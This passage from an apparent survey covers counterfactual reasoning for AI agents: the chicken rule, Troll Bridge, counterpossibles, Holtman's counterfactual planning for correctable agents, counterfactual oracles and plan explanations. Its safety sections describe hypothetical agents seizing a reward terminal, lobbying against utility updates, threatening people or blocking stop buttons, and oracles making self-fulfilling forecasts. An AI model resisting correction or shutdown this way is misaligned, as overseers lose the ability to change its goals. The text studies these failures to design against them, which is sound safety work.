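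These agents don't need to be told where their copies are, because they give more weight to simpler universes. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, since the part the agents share has to be described only once. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with such a prior, an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

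Treating a choice as evidence also misled the model that imitated an expert and became certain it had picked the box with the prize. That model had no hypothesis in which it picked boxes without knowing where the prize was. Meulemans and colleagues require the agent to give some weight to the true universe, including the truth about itself, which game theorists call a grain of truth. The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities. The requirement is hard to meet because the agent must be able to describe a universe that contains it. Their solution uses the same imaginary device as reflective AIXI, so it is an ideal to compare real agents with rather than a program anyone could run.

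Even then, convergence only guarantees good predictions of what actually happens. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs. An agent's beliefs can still be wrong about actions it never takes. For example, a robot that always turns right because it wrongly expects a collision on the left meets this definition. Self-prediction therefore helps an agent deal with copies of itself, but the agent needs something else to correct its beliefs about the alternatives.

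### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule for agents that reason by proof. If the agent can prove that it won't take an action, it must take that action immediately. Researchers call this playing chicken with the universe. Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) builds the rule into an agent that can consult an imaginary device, which reveals whether a given sentence has a proof in the system S:

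1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff u such that S proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets u".
3. Take the action with the highest u.

Suppose S proved that the agent won't take the ten-dollar bill. The first step would then make the agent take it, so S would have proved something false. If S is sound, meaning it proves only true sentences, it can't rule out any of the agent's actions, so the agent never has to take an action because of the first step.

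This also blocks the spurious proof. S can prove from the universe's program that taking the ten yields 10. If it could also prove that taking the ten yields 0, the two results together would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. A sound S can't prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, so it proves only one payoff for each action, and the agent takes the ten.

Slepnev's agent also handles problems that contain copies of it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only the first of two boxes, or both. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the first box if it expects the agent to take only that one, and otherwise leaves it empty. The second box always contains $1,000. In Slepnev's version, the universe runs the agent's program once for the prediction and once for the choice. S can prove that the agent gets $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, so the agent takes one. An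 intervention on the choice alone would favour taking both.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that certain agents need something like the chicken rule. For each action, these agents test possible payoffs in a fixed order and keep the first one they can prove. Suppose the agent begins with "taking the ten yields 0". If S proved that the agent refuses the ten, this conditional would follow vacuously, so the agent would value the ten at 0 and take the five. A proof of refusal would therefore lead to refusal, so by Löb's theorem S proves that the agent refuses.

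If the agent instead begins with the highest possible payoff, a proof that it will refuse the ten would make the ten look as good as possible, so the agent would take it. This order therefore has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees the best result for an agent that knows only its actions and the possible payoffs. The theorem assumes an exhaustive search and a universe where the payoff depends only on the action.

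He still finds the rule unattractive because it prevents the agent from knowing its own behaviour. It's also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its program would keep the rule. The rule has no simple version for agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent could take any action it assigns probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

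Another objection concerns facts correlated with the choice. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before choosing a bill. It might prove that it will picture only a five, and also that if it takes the ten, it will have pictured a ten. The assumption that it takes the ten then leads to a contradiction, even though the agent has never directly proved what it will choose. An exhaustive search would combine the two facts into a proof that the agent refuses the ten, so the chicken rule covers this case. But a search with a time limit may find both facts and stop before combining them.

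The rule also protects only the agent's reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar procedure, which goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to one. Suppose it is used to find the best action for a simple program that always chooses Low, where High would yield 3, Med 2 and Low 1. The procedure can prove that the program doesn't choose Med, so it can also prove that if the program chose Med, it would get 3. If it checks Med before High, it recommends Med. A robot that used this procedure to advise another machine could therefore give vacuous advice, even if the robot's own choices were sound.

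### Trying every action now and then

Agents that learn from experience can keep their alternatives open by sometimes acting at random. Researchers call this epsilon-exploration, after the symbol ε for the small probability of a random action.

The delivery robot turns left only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, which happens at one junction in a million, and it then crashes nine times in ten. Suppose arriving by the left corridor is worth 10, arriving by the slower right corridor is worth 8, and a crash is worth −1,000. From the records of left turns, the robot estimates the value of turning left at 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −899, so it always chooses to turn right.

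Now suppose the robot also turns left at random at one junction in twenty. In a million junctions, it makes about 50,000 safe left turns and one with damaged circuits. The chance of a crash given a left turn falls from 90% to about 0.002%, and the estimated value of turning left rises to 9.98. From then on, the robot turns left except when it explores.

After the robot has switched to the left corridor, it loses about 0.1 per junction on average if it explores by turning right at random at one junction in twenty. If the left corridor had been as dangerous for working robots as for damaged ones, the robot would have lost about 45 per junction by exploring it. A designer can reduce these losses by making the robot explore less often, but the robot then takes longer to correct a mistaken estimate.

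Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could learn that left turns are safe when it explores and still believe that deliberate left turns are dangerous. They suggest making the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do, a probabilistic analogue of the chicken rule.

Even unpredictable exploration gives the wrong answer if a random action has different consequences from a deliberate one. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that applies for a job as a security guard, in a world where all agents explore. The interviewer can read its source code and wants a guard who wouldn't steal, but may overlook a single random theft. Suppose an honest day's work earns 100 and a theft brings in another 500. By exploring, the agent finds that it gets 600 on days when it steals and 100 on other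 days. But if it adopts a policy of stealing, nobody hires it and it gets nothing.

Exploration doesn't help with copies either. Suppose both copies in the prisoner's dilemma normally betray, and each cooperates at random with probability ε, independently of the other. When one tries cooperating, the other almost always betrays. On average, cooperating earns 2ε and betraying earns 1 + 2ε, so the copies learn to keep betraying each other. An intervention gives the same values when p is ε.

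If the copies explored together, they would see that joint cooperation yields 2. A comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposes a similar use of randomness in proofs, and replies object that it works only if the copies share random numbers. Copies on separate machines normally have separate sources of randomness, so the designer would have to know where all the copies are to make them share one.

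### Settling beliefs about excluded actions in advance

Exploration gives each action a positive probability. Alternatively, an agent can give an action probability zero and still have beliefs about what would follow from it. But the ordinary definition of conditional probability doesn't allow this, because it would require dividing by zero. Karl Popper avoided the division by treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio.

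In a Popper function, P(B | A) is a number that the agent has from the start, even if it gives A no chance of happening. Given A, the agent's beliefs follow the usual laws of probability, and A itself is certain. Beliefs under different suppositions must also fit together:

P(B and C | A) = P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

If A has positive probability, this rule gives the same answer as ordinary division. If A has probability zero, the agent's beliefs about what will actually happen don't determine its beliefs given A, so it needs to specify its beliefs given A separately. The economist Roger Myerson used conditional probability systems of this kind in game theory. He showed that when the number of possible outcomes is finite, every such system is a limit of ordinary probabilities that give every outcome a positive probability.

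Suppose a robot turns left deliberately with probability ε and because of damage with probability ε². Given a left turn, the chance of damage is ε²/(ε + ε²) = ε/(1 + ε), which goes to zero as ε shrinks. In the limit, the robot is certain to turn right, but it believes that if it turned left, its circuits would be fine. If we swap the two probabilities, the chance of damage given a left turn goes to one, and the robot expects that if it turned left, it would crash nine times in ten. Both versions are consistent and give the same predictions of the robot's behavior. The designer has to decide which unlikely cause is more likely, much as an agent with a list of beliefs has to decide which to give up first.

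Game theorists need such beliefs for moves that a player is certain not to make, because those moves often explain the player's behavior. Suppose a firm can stay out of a market for a payoff of 2, or enter with a good or a poor product. If it enters, a rival sees that it has entered but not how good the product is, and then either fights or gives way. Each cell lists the firm's payoff first and the rival's second.

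| | Rival gives way | Rival fights |
|---|---|---|
| Firm enters with a good product | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Firm enters with a poor product | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |

If the rival is certain that the firm will stay out, the ordinary definition of conditional probability gives 0/0 for the probability that an entrant's product is good. A conditional probability system supplies a value. Suppose it is 20%. Fighting is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the rival and giving way is worth 1, so the rival would fight. The firm knows this and stays out, so the rival never finds out whether its belief was right.

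But the rival's belief is odd, because a firm with a poor product gets at most 1 by entering and would do better to stay out. Only a good product could make entry worthwhile, so the rival should expect an entrant to have one. The rival would then give way, and the firm would enter and get 3. The conditional probability system prevents the division by zero, but it allows both beliefs, so a bad evaluation can persist because nobody tests it.

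These systems don't help if the action is logically impossible. For an agent that knows its own program and all the program's logical consequences, every action except the one the program outputs is logically impossible. Given a contradiction, a Popper function assigns every statement a probability of one, so the agent's conclusions about those other actions are again vacuous. The agent must therefore treat its program's output as an open question, even though logic determines the answer.

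### Logical inductors and the troll's bridge

Logical inductors, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. They treat these probabilities as prices for bets, and adjust them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An agent that uses a logical inductor can treat what its own program will do as an open question, just as we might be unsure about the millionth digit of π. By exploring, it can then learn from a long series of similar decisions what each action leads to.

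Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a decision problem that defeats this remedy and several others. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a dumb reason, and the agent then gets −10. In the simplest version, this happens if the agent crosses and its proof system is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and it wades by default. It reasons as follows:

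1. Suppose I can prove that crossing yields −10, and I cross anyway.
2. I would cross only if I had also proved that crossing yields something better.
3. The two proofs together show that I don't cross. But I do cross, and my proof system can verify this too, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
5. So if I can prove that crossing yields −10, then it does. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing yields −10.

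The agent wades through the stream. This choice is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up seems wrong.

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* defends the agent's reasoning. If the agent crossed, it would have proved that crossing was a good idea and therefore that its system was consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove that, so the agent is right to expect an explosion. A reply compares this with chess, where players must work out what a move leads to before they can tell whether it is foolish. If they assume only a mad player would make it, they may reject a good move just because they never play it.

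The fault becomes harmful when the agent weighs probabilities. In this version, the agent compares expected payoffs but also follows the chicken rule, crossing if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. It would then never cross for the payoff, so if it did cross, it would be because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent is again certain that crossing yields −10.

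An agent that gave the explosion a 1% chance would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 and cross. Demski's agent would refuse even if the penalty for the explosion were only a millionth of a point, because it is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion and so doesn't weigh the risk.

Exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts a random crossing as dumb. According to *Troll Bridge*, which omits the proof, an agent with a logical inductor may cross many times and get 10 each time, then find the argument from Löb's theorem and stop crossing. It stops because it gives proofs more weight than experience.

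A simple learning agent that never reasons about proofs can do better. If it starts optimistic about the bridge, it crosses deliberately and gets 10 each time. If it starts pessimistic, it crosses only when exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge every time, so it may never learn that deliberate crossings are safe.

Demski compares the problem with a well-known objection to evidential decision theory. Suppose a lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent that treats smoking as evidence of the lesion refuses to smoke, although refusing does not prevent cancer. Similarly, the agent at the bridge avoids crossing because crossing would be evidence that its reasoning is faulty.

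A vacuous conditional often depends on a proof that its antecedent is false, so an agent could try to filter out such conditionals by trusting "if A, then C" only when the conditional's proof is much shorter than any disproof of A. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where this filter fails. Action 1 yields 10 if the agent's proof system is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that action 1 yields 10.

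The system proves, by an argument like the one about the bridge, that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. But it can't prove that the agent won't take action 1, because it would then follow vacuously that action 1 yields 10, and the agent would take it. The conditional therefore passes the test, because it has a proof and its antecedent has no disproof of any length. Yet if the system is consistent, action 1 would have yielded 10.

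The chicken rule excludes spurious proofs, but it also gives the troll something to punish. Demski warns against dropping the rule, because spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. He also considers whether the bridge is too hard a test. That seems fair when designing a practical agent, since few environments punish an agent for its reasons. It is less satisfactory for a theory of counterfactuals, because the agent knows exactly how the troll behaves and still misjudges what would happen if it crossed.

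*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* mentions two ways for the agent to cross. One is to let it keep some doubt about statements it has proved. The other is to evaluate actions by counterfactuals that are separate from the conditionals it can prove. The agent can then accept the proof that either it doesn't cross or it gets −10, and still believe that if it did cross, it would get 10. But this second belief needs a source, such as a causal model, which can fail when there are copies of the agent.

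### Which impossible world is closest?

If an agent's program makes it turn right, it is as impossible for that program to return "left" as it is for 2 + 2 to equal 5. Counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are called counterpossibles, and philosophers disagree about whether any of them can be false.

Vacuists, including David Lewis and Timothy Williamson, hold that all counterpossibles are vacuously true. This follows from the closest-world account if every world is possible. Yet most people would accept "If water were hydrogen peroxide, life would not exist" and reject "If water were hydrogen peroxide, we would all be just fine". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson attributes these judgments to a rule of thumb that usually works but fails for impossible antecedents. Nina Emery and Christopher Hill argue that the second sentence is true but suggests something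 false.

An agent can't choose between actions if every conditional about what they would lead to is true. A vacuist could accept this and advise the agent to use an intervention, that is, to ask about something possible, such as what would happen if a different program controlled the robot.

Their opponents, including Daniel Nolan and Francesco Berto, add impossible worlds to the account. We can think of an impossible world as a set of sentences that couldn't all be true together. A counterpossible is true if its consequent holds in the closest worlds, possible or not, where its antecedent holds. This allows "if I turned left, I would arrive on time" to be true and "if I turned left, I would fall down the lift shaft" to be false.

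But each of these outcomes occurs in some impossible world. In both worlds, the robot's program is unchanged, yet it returns "left". The answer depends on which world is closer to the actual one, and the encyclopedia lists this as an open question. It also mentions a worry that if worlds can break any law of logic, nearly every principle of counterfactual reasoning has exceptions. Without a ranking of impossible worlds, the agent may be able to conclude almost nothing from an impossible supposition beyond the supposition itself, whereas under vacuism it can conclude anything.

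In some cases, we seem to know which impossible world is meant. Soares and Fallenstein use the conjecture P = NP, which says roughly that if a solution to a problem is easy to check, it is also easy to find. Most experts think it's false. If it were true, much of the encryption on the internet might be easy to break, and that would still seem right to say after someone had disproved the conjecture. We can follow the argument from fast solutions to broken codes without asking what else would be different in mathematics. But when Soares and Fallenstein consider a change in a program's output, they ask which laws of logic would fail and how that would affect other programs, and they aren't sure that a general answer exists.

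Barbara Vetter proposes that counterpossibles can be false only when we read them as being about evidence. On this reading, the robot asks what it should conclude if it found that it was turning left. It might reasonably conclude that its circuits were damaged. This reasoning is useful for diagnosing a fault, but it is also what made the robot avoid a safe corridor.

Alexander Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak suggest that when a counterpossible isn't vacuous, its antecedent changes how we interpret some of the words. They call such sentences counterconventionals. Under the new interpretation, the antecedent describes something possible, so we don't need to rank impossible worlds. In the robot's case, "this program returns 'left'" could then be about a different program that does return "left".

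If a second robot runs the same program, the agent has to decide whether "this program" now refers to a different program in both robots or only in its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is better on the first reading and betrayal on the second. The theory explains how either reading could make sense, but the agent still has to choose between them.

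## Planning in a model that is false on purpose

A designer can give an agent a false world model deliberately, to keep a certain fact from affecting its choices. The agent first learns a model of the real world that is as accurate as possible. A program then edits a copy, and the agent works out the best action in the edited copy and takes that action in the real world. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, calls this counterfactual planning. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning hypothetical machines that match or exceed people at general problem solving.)

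Holtman introduces the editing with a dice game. In the factual model, a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. The edited model changes only the red die, which now has a six on every face. Holtman puts the probability that the edited game gives the higher score at 5/6. This assumes that the green die lands the same way in both games, so the scores are equal only if the red die in the factual game shows a six. If the green die were thrown separately for each game, the probability would be about 74%, so even in a model this small, somebody has to decide what the two games share.

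A player who throws two ones and scores 12 has refuted the factual model if it is a theory about the game, but has made a mistake if it is a specification. Holtman uses edited models to specify how an agent should choose, so their being false is not an objection to them.

### An agent whose goal people can change

Holtman describes each agent with two diagrams, one of a learning world and one of a planning world. In the learning world, the agent acts, records each state, action and next state, and learns to predict the next state from the current state and an action. The planning world starts from the current state and uses these predictions to add up future rewards. The agent finds the best policy for the planning world, takes that policy's first action in the learning world, and then builds a new planning world.

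A factual planner plans in a world that is as accurate as its learning allows. Perhaps the simplest way to make the planning world false on purpose is to end it after a fixed number of steps, so that the agent never works toward results that would come after that.

A more elaborate design lets people replace the agent's reward function through an input terminal when they find a mistake in it. Suppose the current function gives a reward of 1 per paperclip. In this step, the agent can either make ten paperclips or seize the terminal and enter a function that gives a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ per step.

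| Action | Reward now | Next step, factual planner | Next step, edited planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | at most 10 | at most 10 |
| Seize the terminal | 0 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | at most 10 |

The factual planner seizes the terminal. It would try even with only a 1% chance of winning a fight against the people in its way.

In the factual diagram, arrows run from each future terminal signal to the reward and the action at that step. Holtman makes the reward arrows start from the present signal instead, and deletes the arrows to the actions. In the resulting planning world, the present reward function applies forever, whatever anyone later enters at the terminal. Seizing the terminal would therefore gain the agent nothing and leave it with ten fewer paperclips. People can still change the agent's goal in the real world, because a new function becomes the present signal at the next step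 and the agent uses it to build its next planning world.

The edit makes the agent indifferent to the future signal, meaning its expected reward is the same whichever signal arrives. A designer can check this without running the agent by confirming that no chain of arrows leads from an action through a future signal to a reward.

### What the guarantee assumes

The programmer draws the diagram's arrows by hand and the agent learns only how states follow from each other, so nobody has to find the terminal signal inside a learned model to make the edit. But the diagram has to match the actual machine. The "signal" is the digital signal that reaches the agent's processor. The physical terminal is part of the rest of the world, and the agent may still take it apart for scrap metal. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying scrap closer by.

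The agent must also have learned roughly what its actions do, including actions it has not tried. The edit removes only the direct incentive. In a related design, the agent plans as if pressing its stop button had no effect on its later actions. It might still plan to threaten people into making paperclips, and predict that the threats would work better if it first blocked their access to the button. It might also build a second machine without a stop button.

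### An oracle scored as if nobody read its answer

An AI system that only answers questions, which researchers call an oracle, can still affect events because people act on its answers. Suppose a company will make a profit of 6 if nobody hears a forecast. If investors hear one, the profit will be 4.2 (70% of 6) plus 60% of the forecast. A forecast of 6 then leads to a profit of 7.8, but a forecast of 10.5 leads to 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would learn to announce 10.5, a forecast that is accurate only because the oracle announced it.

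*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Occasionally, a random device hides the forecast from everyone, and an automated system later scores it against the outcome. The rest of the time, people read the forecast and the oracle gets a score of 0 whatever happens.

Let o be the answer, F the outcome and ε the probability that the answer goes unread. With a score of −(F − o)² for unread answers, the expected score is ε times the average of −(F − o)² over unread cases. The best answer is therefore the average outcome in those cases, which the answer can't influence. For the company, the expected score is −ε(6 − o)²:

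| Chance that nobody reads the answer | Answer 6 | Answer 10.5 | Answer 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −2.0 | −884 |
| 1% | 0 | −0.2 | −88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As long as ε is positive, 6 is the best answer. If ε is 0, every answer has the same score, so training does not favor 6. The average profit in unread cases is then undefined, like the delivery robot's chance of arriving on time after a turn it never takes. A small ε also slows learning. When ε is 1%, a thousand questions produce only about ten scores.

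*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) equates the counterfactual oracle with a familiar kind of machine learning. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the oracle's situation with two linked copies of the world. The reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the other one.

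Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, using the 70% and 60% rule above. Its error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody read, but not for those that became public. The design should produce this result, but users who read a forecast of 6 have to remember that the company will make 7.8.

The method works only for questions whose answers someone will measure even when the forecast stays hidden. If doctors try a medical treatment only after reading a favourable forecast, an oracle can't learn to predict whether the treatment would work.

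Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer goes unread. Suppose two oracles forecast the company's profit, and a separate random device for each hides its answer one time in a hundred. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, investors nearly always read the second's, so the first learns to predict a profit that the second has influenced, and vice versa. Both forecasts settle at o = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o), which gives about 10.4, almost the self-fulfilling forecast. If one device hid both answers at the same time, both oracles would return to forecasting 6.

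Holtman proposes an oracle that plans in a model where people always see a blank screen, so no answers need to be hidden in the real world. But if the real screen is never blank, the oracle's records don't show how people behave when it is. Holtman suggests learning this from occasions when people read an answer to an unrelated question, which gave them as little information as a blank screen would. Otherwise, the designer has to hide some answers.

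### Four ways to ignore a street brawl

The oracle's forecasts for cases where nobody reads its answer are useful because a random device decides which answers go unread. If answers went unread only during power cuts, the oracle would learn to forecast profits during power cuts. Most suppositions don't involve a random device, so the designer has to specify what "if this had not happened" means.

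*Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* uses a murder trial to compare several readings of a counterfactual. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that the accused, RM, took part in a street brawl. The judge tells the jury to act as if the journalist had not said this. The jurors have also seen RM's tattoo, which marks him as a member of the Montague gang, and they know that every member joined the brawl.

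To compare the readings numerically, suppose the rest of the evidence makes RM 95% likely to be guilty, and the jury convicts if guilt is more than 90% likely. Before the journalist spoke, the probability of a conspiracy to frame an innocent RM was 1%. Without a brawl or a conspiracy, the probability that the journalist and the judge would have said what they did was only 0.1%. Suppose the jury must also decide whether the witnesses need protection from RM's gang.

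| Reading | Did the journalist and judge say it? | Is RM in the gang? | Chance of guilt | Verdict | Protect witnesses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, with all observations kept | Yes | Yes | 9% | Acquit | Yes |
| Evidential | Yes | No | 9% | Acquit | No |
| Closest world | No | No | 95% | Convict | No |
| Causal, with later events replayed | No | Yes | 95% | Convict | Yes |

On the post's causal reading, the juror cuts the brawl off from its causes and sets it to "did not happen". She still accepts everything she has seen and heard, so she has to explain why anyone mentioned a brawl. The probability of a conspiracy rises to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or 91%, and the chance of guilt falls to 0.09 × 0.95, or 9%.

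On the evidential reading, she treats the absence of a brawl as evidence and cuts no causal links. RM then can't belong to the gang, so she needs another explanation for his tattoo, such as a mad tattooist who works on people in their sleep. In the table, the tattooist is unrelated to the murder, although the post suggests that such an oddity might make her doubt RM's guilt further.

On the closest-world reading, she may also give up observations. She imagines a trial in which RM has no tattoo and nobody mentions a brawl, and judges him on the remaining evidence.

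The last row, which is not in the post, uses the three steps of abduction, action and prediction from structural causal models. Gang membership stays because it came before the brawl, while the remarks in court disappear because the brawl led to them. This approach arguably follows the judge's instruction most closely, since the judge excluded the brawl but not the tattoo.

A juror who watched RM plan the brawl for days would have to give up much more. In such cases, the post recommends reasoning from the closest model that a non-expert might have. A palaeontologist told to assume that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago, instead of 66 million, could also reason from a non-expert's model. Which model is closest depends on the purpose of the supposition. A commenter objects that most of the work remains, because a program still has to find the model that common sense would choose.

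### Plans made for the wrong world

An edited model leads to bad plans when the false part affects more than the designer intended. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) simulated an earlier version of the terminal agent, which he says chooses exactly the same actions as the later one. The agent runs a car factory for 25 steps and at first earns twice as much for a petrol car as for an electric one. After six steps, people upload a new utility function that penalizes petrol cars. The agent can delay this by building slightly fewer cars and spending the freed resources on lobbying. It lobbied only when it lacked the safety mechanism, and with enough influence it then prevented the change altogether.

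In a second simulation, the agent lobbied again. In its false model, it goes on building petrol cars after the upload because later signals have no effect there. The people in the model conclude that the factory has a fault and disable its petrol machinery by force, so delaying the upload delays the attack. At medium levels of influence, the agent therefore lobbied against the upload in the real world, even though it would have obeyed the new function there and nobody would have attacked.

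Holtman warns that the terminal agent could become more dangerous if designers tried to discourage it from fighting people by giving the people in its planning world weapons they don't have in reality. In the factory, for example, stronger people would make the imagined attack worse and give the agent more reason to prevent the upload.

Planning in the false model also wastes resources. In one run, the agent stopped production just before the upload to build extra petrol machinery, which it never used. In another, it skipped maintenance on the electric machinery because the machinery had no future use in its model. The machinery broke soon after the upload, and the factory produced nothing more. Adding a penalty term to the reward function corrected this. A designer can check for such losses by also running the agent's plan in the unedited model, but if the agent uses the result to choose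 its plan, the removed incentive will return.

The designer ran these simulations himself and gave the agent a perfect predictive model, so they can't show what happens when the agent has to learn one. There seem to be no independent tests of counterfactual planning with a learned model.

Learning could restore the fact that the edit removed. Suppose a robot's records show that it always stands still after someone presses its stop button. The robot stops because its controller sends no movement commands after a press, but the records fit equally well with a model in which the button locks the wheels. If the robot learns that model, its planning world will predict that a press ends all production, and the robot will have a reason to stop people from pressing the button even though the edit is still in place.

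Holtman discusses a similar fault, in which a learned model ignores the proposed action and predicts what the agent's own processor would have done. Such a model can fit every record and still fail when tested with an action that the agent would not have chosen. He expects a preference for simpler models, together with random exploration, to prevent this in most cases. For the stop button, the designer can test what the learned model predicts when a movement command follows a press. If it predicts that the robot stays still, the model has relearned the removed fact. Correcting it requires records of movement commands sent after a press. The designer should collect these in a simulator or on a test bench, since a robot in use should never move once someone has pressed its stop button.

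## Explaining a plan by what would have changed it

Designers can edit a planner's model to control what the planner does. Users can also edit the model to find out why the planner chose a particular plan.

Research on this mostly uses classical planning problems, which consist of facts that can be true or false, actions, an initial state and a goal. Each action has a precondition, which must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's precondition holds when the action is taken and the goal holds at the end.

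Suppose a planner has a truck deliver meat before coffee. If a user asks "Why this order and not the other?", the planner can look for another plan for the same problem. If the user asks "What would have to be different for the truck to deliver the coffee first?", the answer is a change to the problem itself, such as a new road.

For *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three settings and collected 168 questions. About 90% of the questions were about why the plan did one thing rather than another. The most common kind (75 questions) was about why the plan included a certain action at all.

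### Planning again with one more constraint

When a user asks why a plan does one thing rather than another, Krarup and colleagues turn the user's alternative into a constraint, add it to the problem and run the same planner again. The user then compares the two plans.

The planner needs no changes. To force an action into the plan, the program adds a fact, "action done", which starts out false. The action makes it true, and the goal requires it to be true. To forbid an action, the program adds a fact, "action not done", which starts out true. The action makes it false, and the goal requires it to be true. Every plan for the new problem is also valid for the original one.

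The main example is a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. Only one robot fits at a shelf. One pallet has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and a second from shelf 6 to shelf 1. Before a robot can unload at a shelf, a robot that isn't carrying a pallet has to set up that shelf. In the best plan, Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1 and drives on to shelf 2, while Jerry delivers both pallets. This takes 20 minutes.

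| The user asks why | Constraint | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tom doesn't load the second pallet | Tom loads it at some point | 23.5 minutes |
| Tom drives from shelf 1 to shelf 2 | Tom doesn't make this trip | 23.5 minutes |
| Tom sets up shelf 1 so early | Tom does it at least 8 minutes later | 27.5 minutes |
| Tom doesn't set up shelf 4 | Tom sets it up | 23 minutes |
| Tom sets up shelf 6 instead of loading the second pallet | Tom loads the pallet at that moment | None |

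Tom has nothing to do at shelf 2, but he goes there so that Jerry can get in to unload at shelf 1. In the new plan, Tom makes room by going back for the second pallet and delivering it, which takes 3.5 minutes longer. The user has to see both plans, because they couldn't infer from the extra time alone that Tom would block the shelf.

The first and last rows give different answers to nearly the same question. In the last row, the program keeps the original plan up to the point where Jerry is already carrying the first pallet. If Tom then loads the second, neither robot can set up a shelf, so neither can unload. In the first row, the planner can rearrange the whole plan, and it has Tom set up both shelves before loading. An explanation should therefore state how much of the original plan the alternative keeps.

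The answer about shelf 4 is true but nearly useless. In the new plan, Tom makes a detour, sets up the shelf and carries on as before. A user who asked because shelf 4 might be useful learns only how much time the detour adds. Krarup and colleagues also tried a stricter constraint, under which the user's action must lead to one of the goals through a chain of effects. The planner then produced a 29-minute plan in which Tom puts a pallet down at shelf 4 and picks it up again. This satisfies the constraint, but the plan would still be valid if Tom didn't set up the shelf or unload and reload the pallet there.

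### What the comparison proves

If the new plan scores better than the original, the original was not the best, because the new plan was available all along. The right answer to "why not do it the other way?" is then that there was no good reason. The new plan often scored better when Krarup and colleagues tested the method on harder problems with randomly generated questions. In one case, replacing a single action cut the plan's length from 256 to 171.

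If the planner returns a worse plan when given the user's constraint, that doesn't prove the user's idea is worse unless the planner has found the best plan that satisfies the constraint. Many planners stop at a reasonably good plan, so a better version of the user's idea may exist.

The planner may also fail to find a plan. For the last question in the table, the deadlock proves that no plan exists, which is a good explanation. But in the tests, the planner failed to solve 86 of 840 constrained problems within the few minutes allowed, and running out of time doesn't prove that no plan exists.

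If no valid plan has Tom loading the pallet at that moment, it is vacuously true both that every such plan takes less than a minute and that every such plan takes more than a year. A program that recorded an infinite duration whenever the planner returned nothing would report that the user's alternative was "slower", whether it was impossible or just hard to find. The program should instead distinguish between cases where no plan exists and cases where the planner found none in time.

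### Changing the problem instead of the plan

Sometimes there is no original plan to compare with. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) gives the example of a truck that has to take meat to a butchery and coffee to a coffee shop. The truck and the goods are at a depot. The driver is at the coffee shop and can't walk to the depot, so nobody can deliver anything. In such cases, it is useful to ask what would have to change for a plan to exist.

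Their method starts with a list of permitted changes. The cost of an altered problem is the smallest number of permitted changes that leads to it from the original. The user also specifies a property of plans, such as "the truck visits the coffee shop before the butchery", in a logic with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". There are two kinds of answer:

- An existential scenario is the cheapest altered problem in which at least one valid plan has the property.
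- A universal scenario is the cheapest altered problem that has a valid plan and in which all valid plans have the property.

The existential scenario can be the original problem, unchanged, if some plans for it have the property but the planner picked one that doesn't. This is worth telling the user, who can then ask for a plan that has the property.

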